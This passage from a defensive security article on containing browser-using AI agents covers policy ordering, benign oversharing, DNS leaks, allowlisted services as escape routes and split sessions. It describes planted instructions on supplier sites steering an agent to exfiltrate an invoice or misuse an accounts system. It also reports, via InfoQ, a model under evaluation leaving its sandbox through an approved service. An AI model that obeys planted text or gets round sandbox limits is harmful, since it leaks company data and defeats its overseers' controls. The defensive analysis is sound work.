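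If those connections stayed open, a download that began under the wide policy could finish after the change, and a program could keep using a tunnel to a host that the new policy forbids. Browsers make this more likely because they hold connections open and reuse them.

For the clerk, a change of policy would also work best from wide to narrow. The agent could first research packaging suppliers on the open web. The broker would then close those connections and allow only the portal and the accounts system. In the opposite order, the invoice would already be in the model's conversation when the broker opened the web, and closing the connections to the portal and the accounts system wouldn't remove it. Even in the safer order, an instruction planted on a supplier's site would stay in the conversation and could lead the agent to misuse the accounts system.

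### What still gets out through permitted destinations

The agent can send confidential data to an approved host even without an attack. While researching packaging, it might ask a new supplier for a quote and paste in the current supplier's invoice to show what the company pays now. The agent has a legitimate reason to ask the new supplier's site about prices, but the invoice is confidential.

Tran and colleagues call this benign oversharing. In their example, medical details that belong in a health app become a privacy violation when they reach a restaurant-booking service. They propose judging such transfers by "contextual integrity", the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory, which considers the sender, the recipient, the person the information concerns, the kind of information and the terms on which it moves. They would turn the theory's norms into a check that runs on every transfer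 outside the agent. The check would need accurately labelled data, and they leave open how detailed the permissions should be.

Name lookups are a second way for data to get out. A broker can't limit a research agent to listed names, so the DNS leak from the Trail of Bits attack becomes possible again. NVIDIA recommends limiting lookups to trusted resolvers, but those resolvers normally still forward the query to the attacker's server. The company would also have to watch for lookups of long or unusual names, or accept the leak.

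An approved service may also give the agent access to destinations that aren't on the allowlist. InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI model under internal evaluation left its sandbox through an approved service and reached Hugging Face's internal systems. According to InfoQ, GitLab's analysis treats every service on an allowlist as something the agent might exploit.

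A browser agent can reach many such services. A translation site may fetch any page the agent names, and a document-sharing site may let the agent publish a file to strangers. Anthropic similarly warns about allowing a broad domain such as `github.com`, where an attacker can also have an account. The company using the agent should therefore ask what each approved service can do on the agent's behalf, as well as who runs it.

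InfoQ recommends that sensitive services authenticate every request rather than trust those from an approved environment. It also suggests monitoring for agents that fail repeatedly and then try other approaches. An agent that tries an unknown host, then a numerical address, then a file-sharing site would fit that pattern, even if the file-sharing site is permitted.

### Separate sessions for research and private data

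Supporters of narrow boundaries say a company can address the problem of open browsing by splitting the work so that no session has access to both private data and the open web. Trail of Bits similarly recommends running an agent's tools in a browser without the user's cookies or history.

The research session would have wide web access but no saved logins, no company files and no route to the accounts system. An agent that followed a planted instruction to send the invoice somewhere couldn't do so, because it wouldn't have the invoice. The second session would have the invoice and access to the accounts system, but could connect only to a strict list of hosts.

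The research session can still leak information, including what the clerk writes in the request. If the clerk writes that the company pays €4,000 a month and wants a better price, an attacker's page may be able to extract that figure. The clerk can ask for current packaging prices instead. The company should also delete the research browser's profile after each task. NVIDIA recommends managing a sandbox's lifetime because a sandbox that stays in use can accumulate secrets and company material.

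Splitting the work makes the agent less useful. The research agent can't compare a quote with the company's past invoices, so the clerk or another program has to combine the results. The company also has to maintain two environments.

Results copied from the research session may contain a planted instruction. A program could pass on only a few fixed fields, such as the supplier's name, the product and the price, and reject anything that doesn't fit. This would remove most opportunities for an attack, but it would also discard details such as delivery terms unless they had their own field.

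Some tasks need both private data and the open web throughout. If the clerk wants to check every line of an invoice against public prices, the product names have to go from the private session to the research session. An invoice with 40 lines could require 40 transfers, but the private session could produce one list of products, without quantities or prices, for the clerk to read before the research starts.
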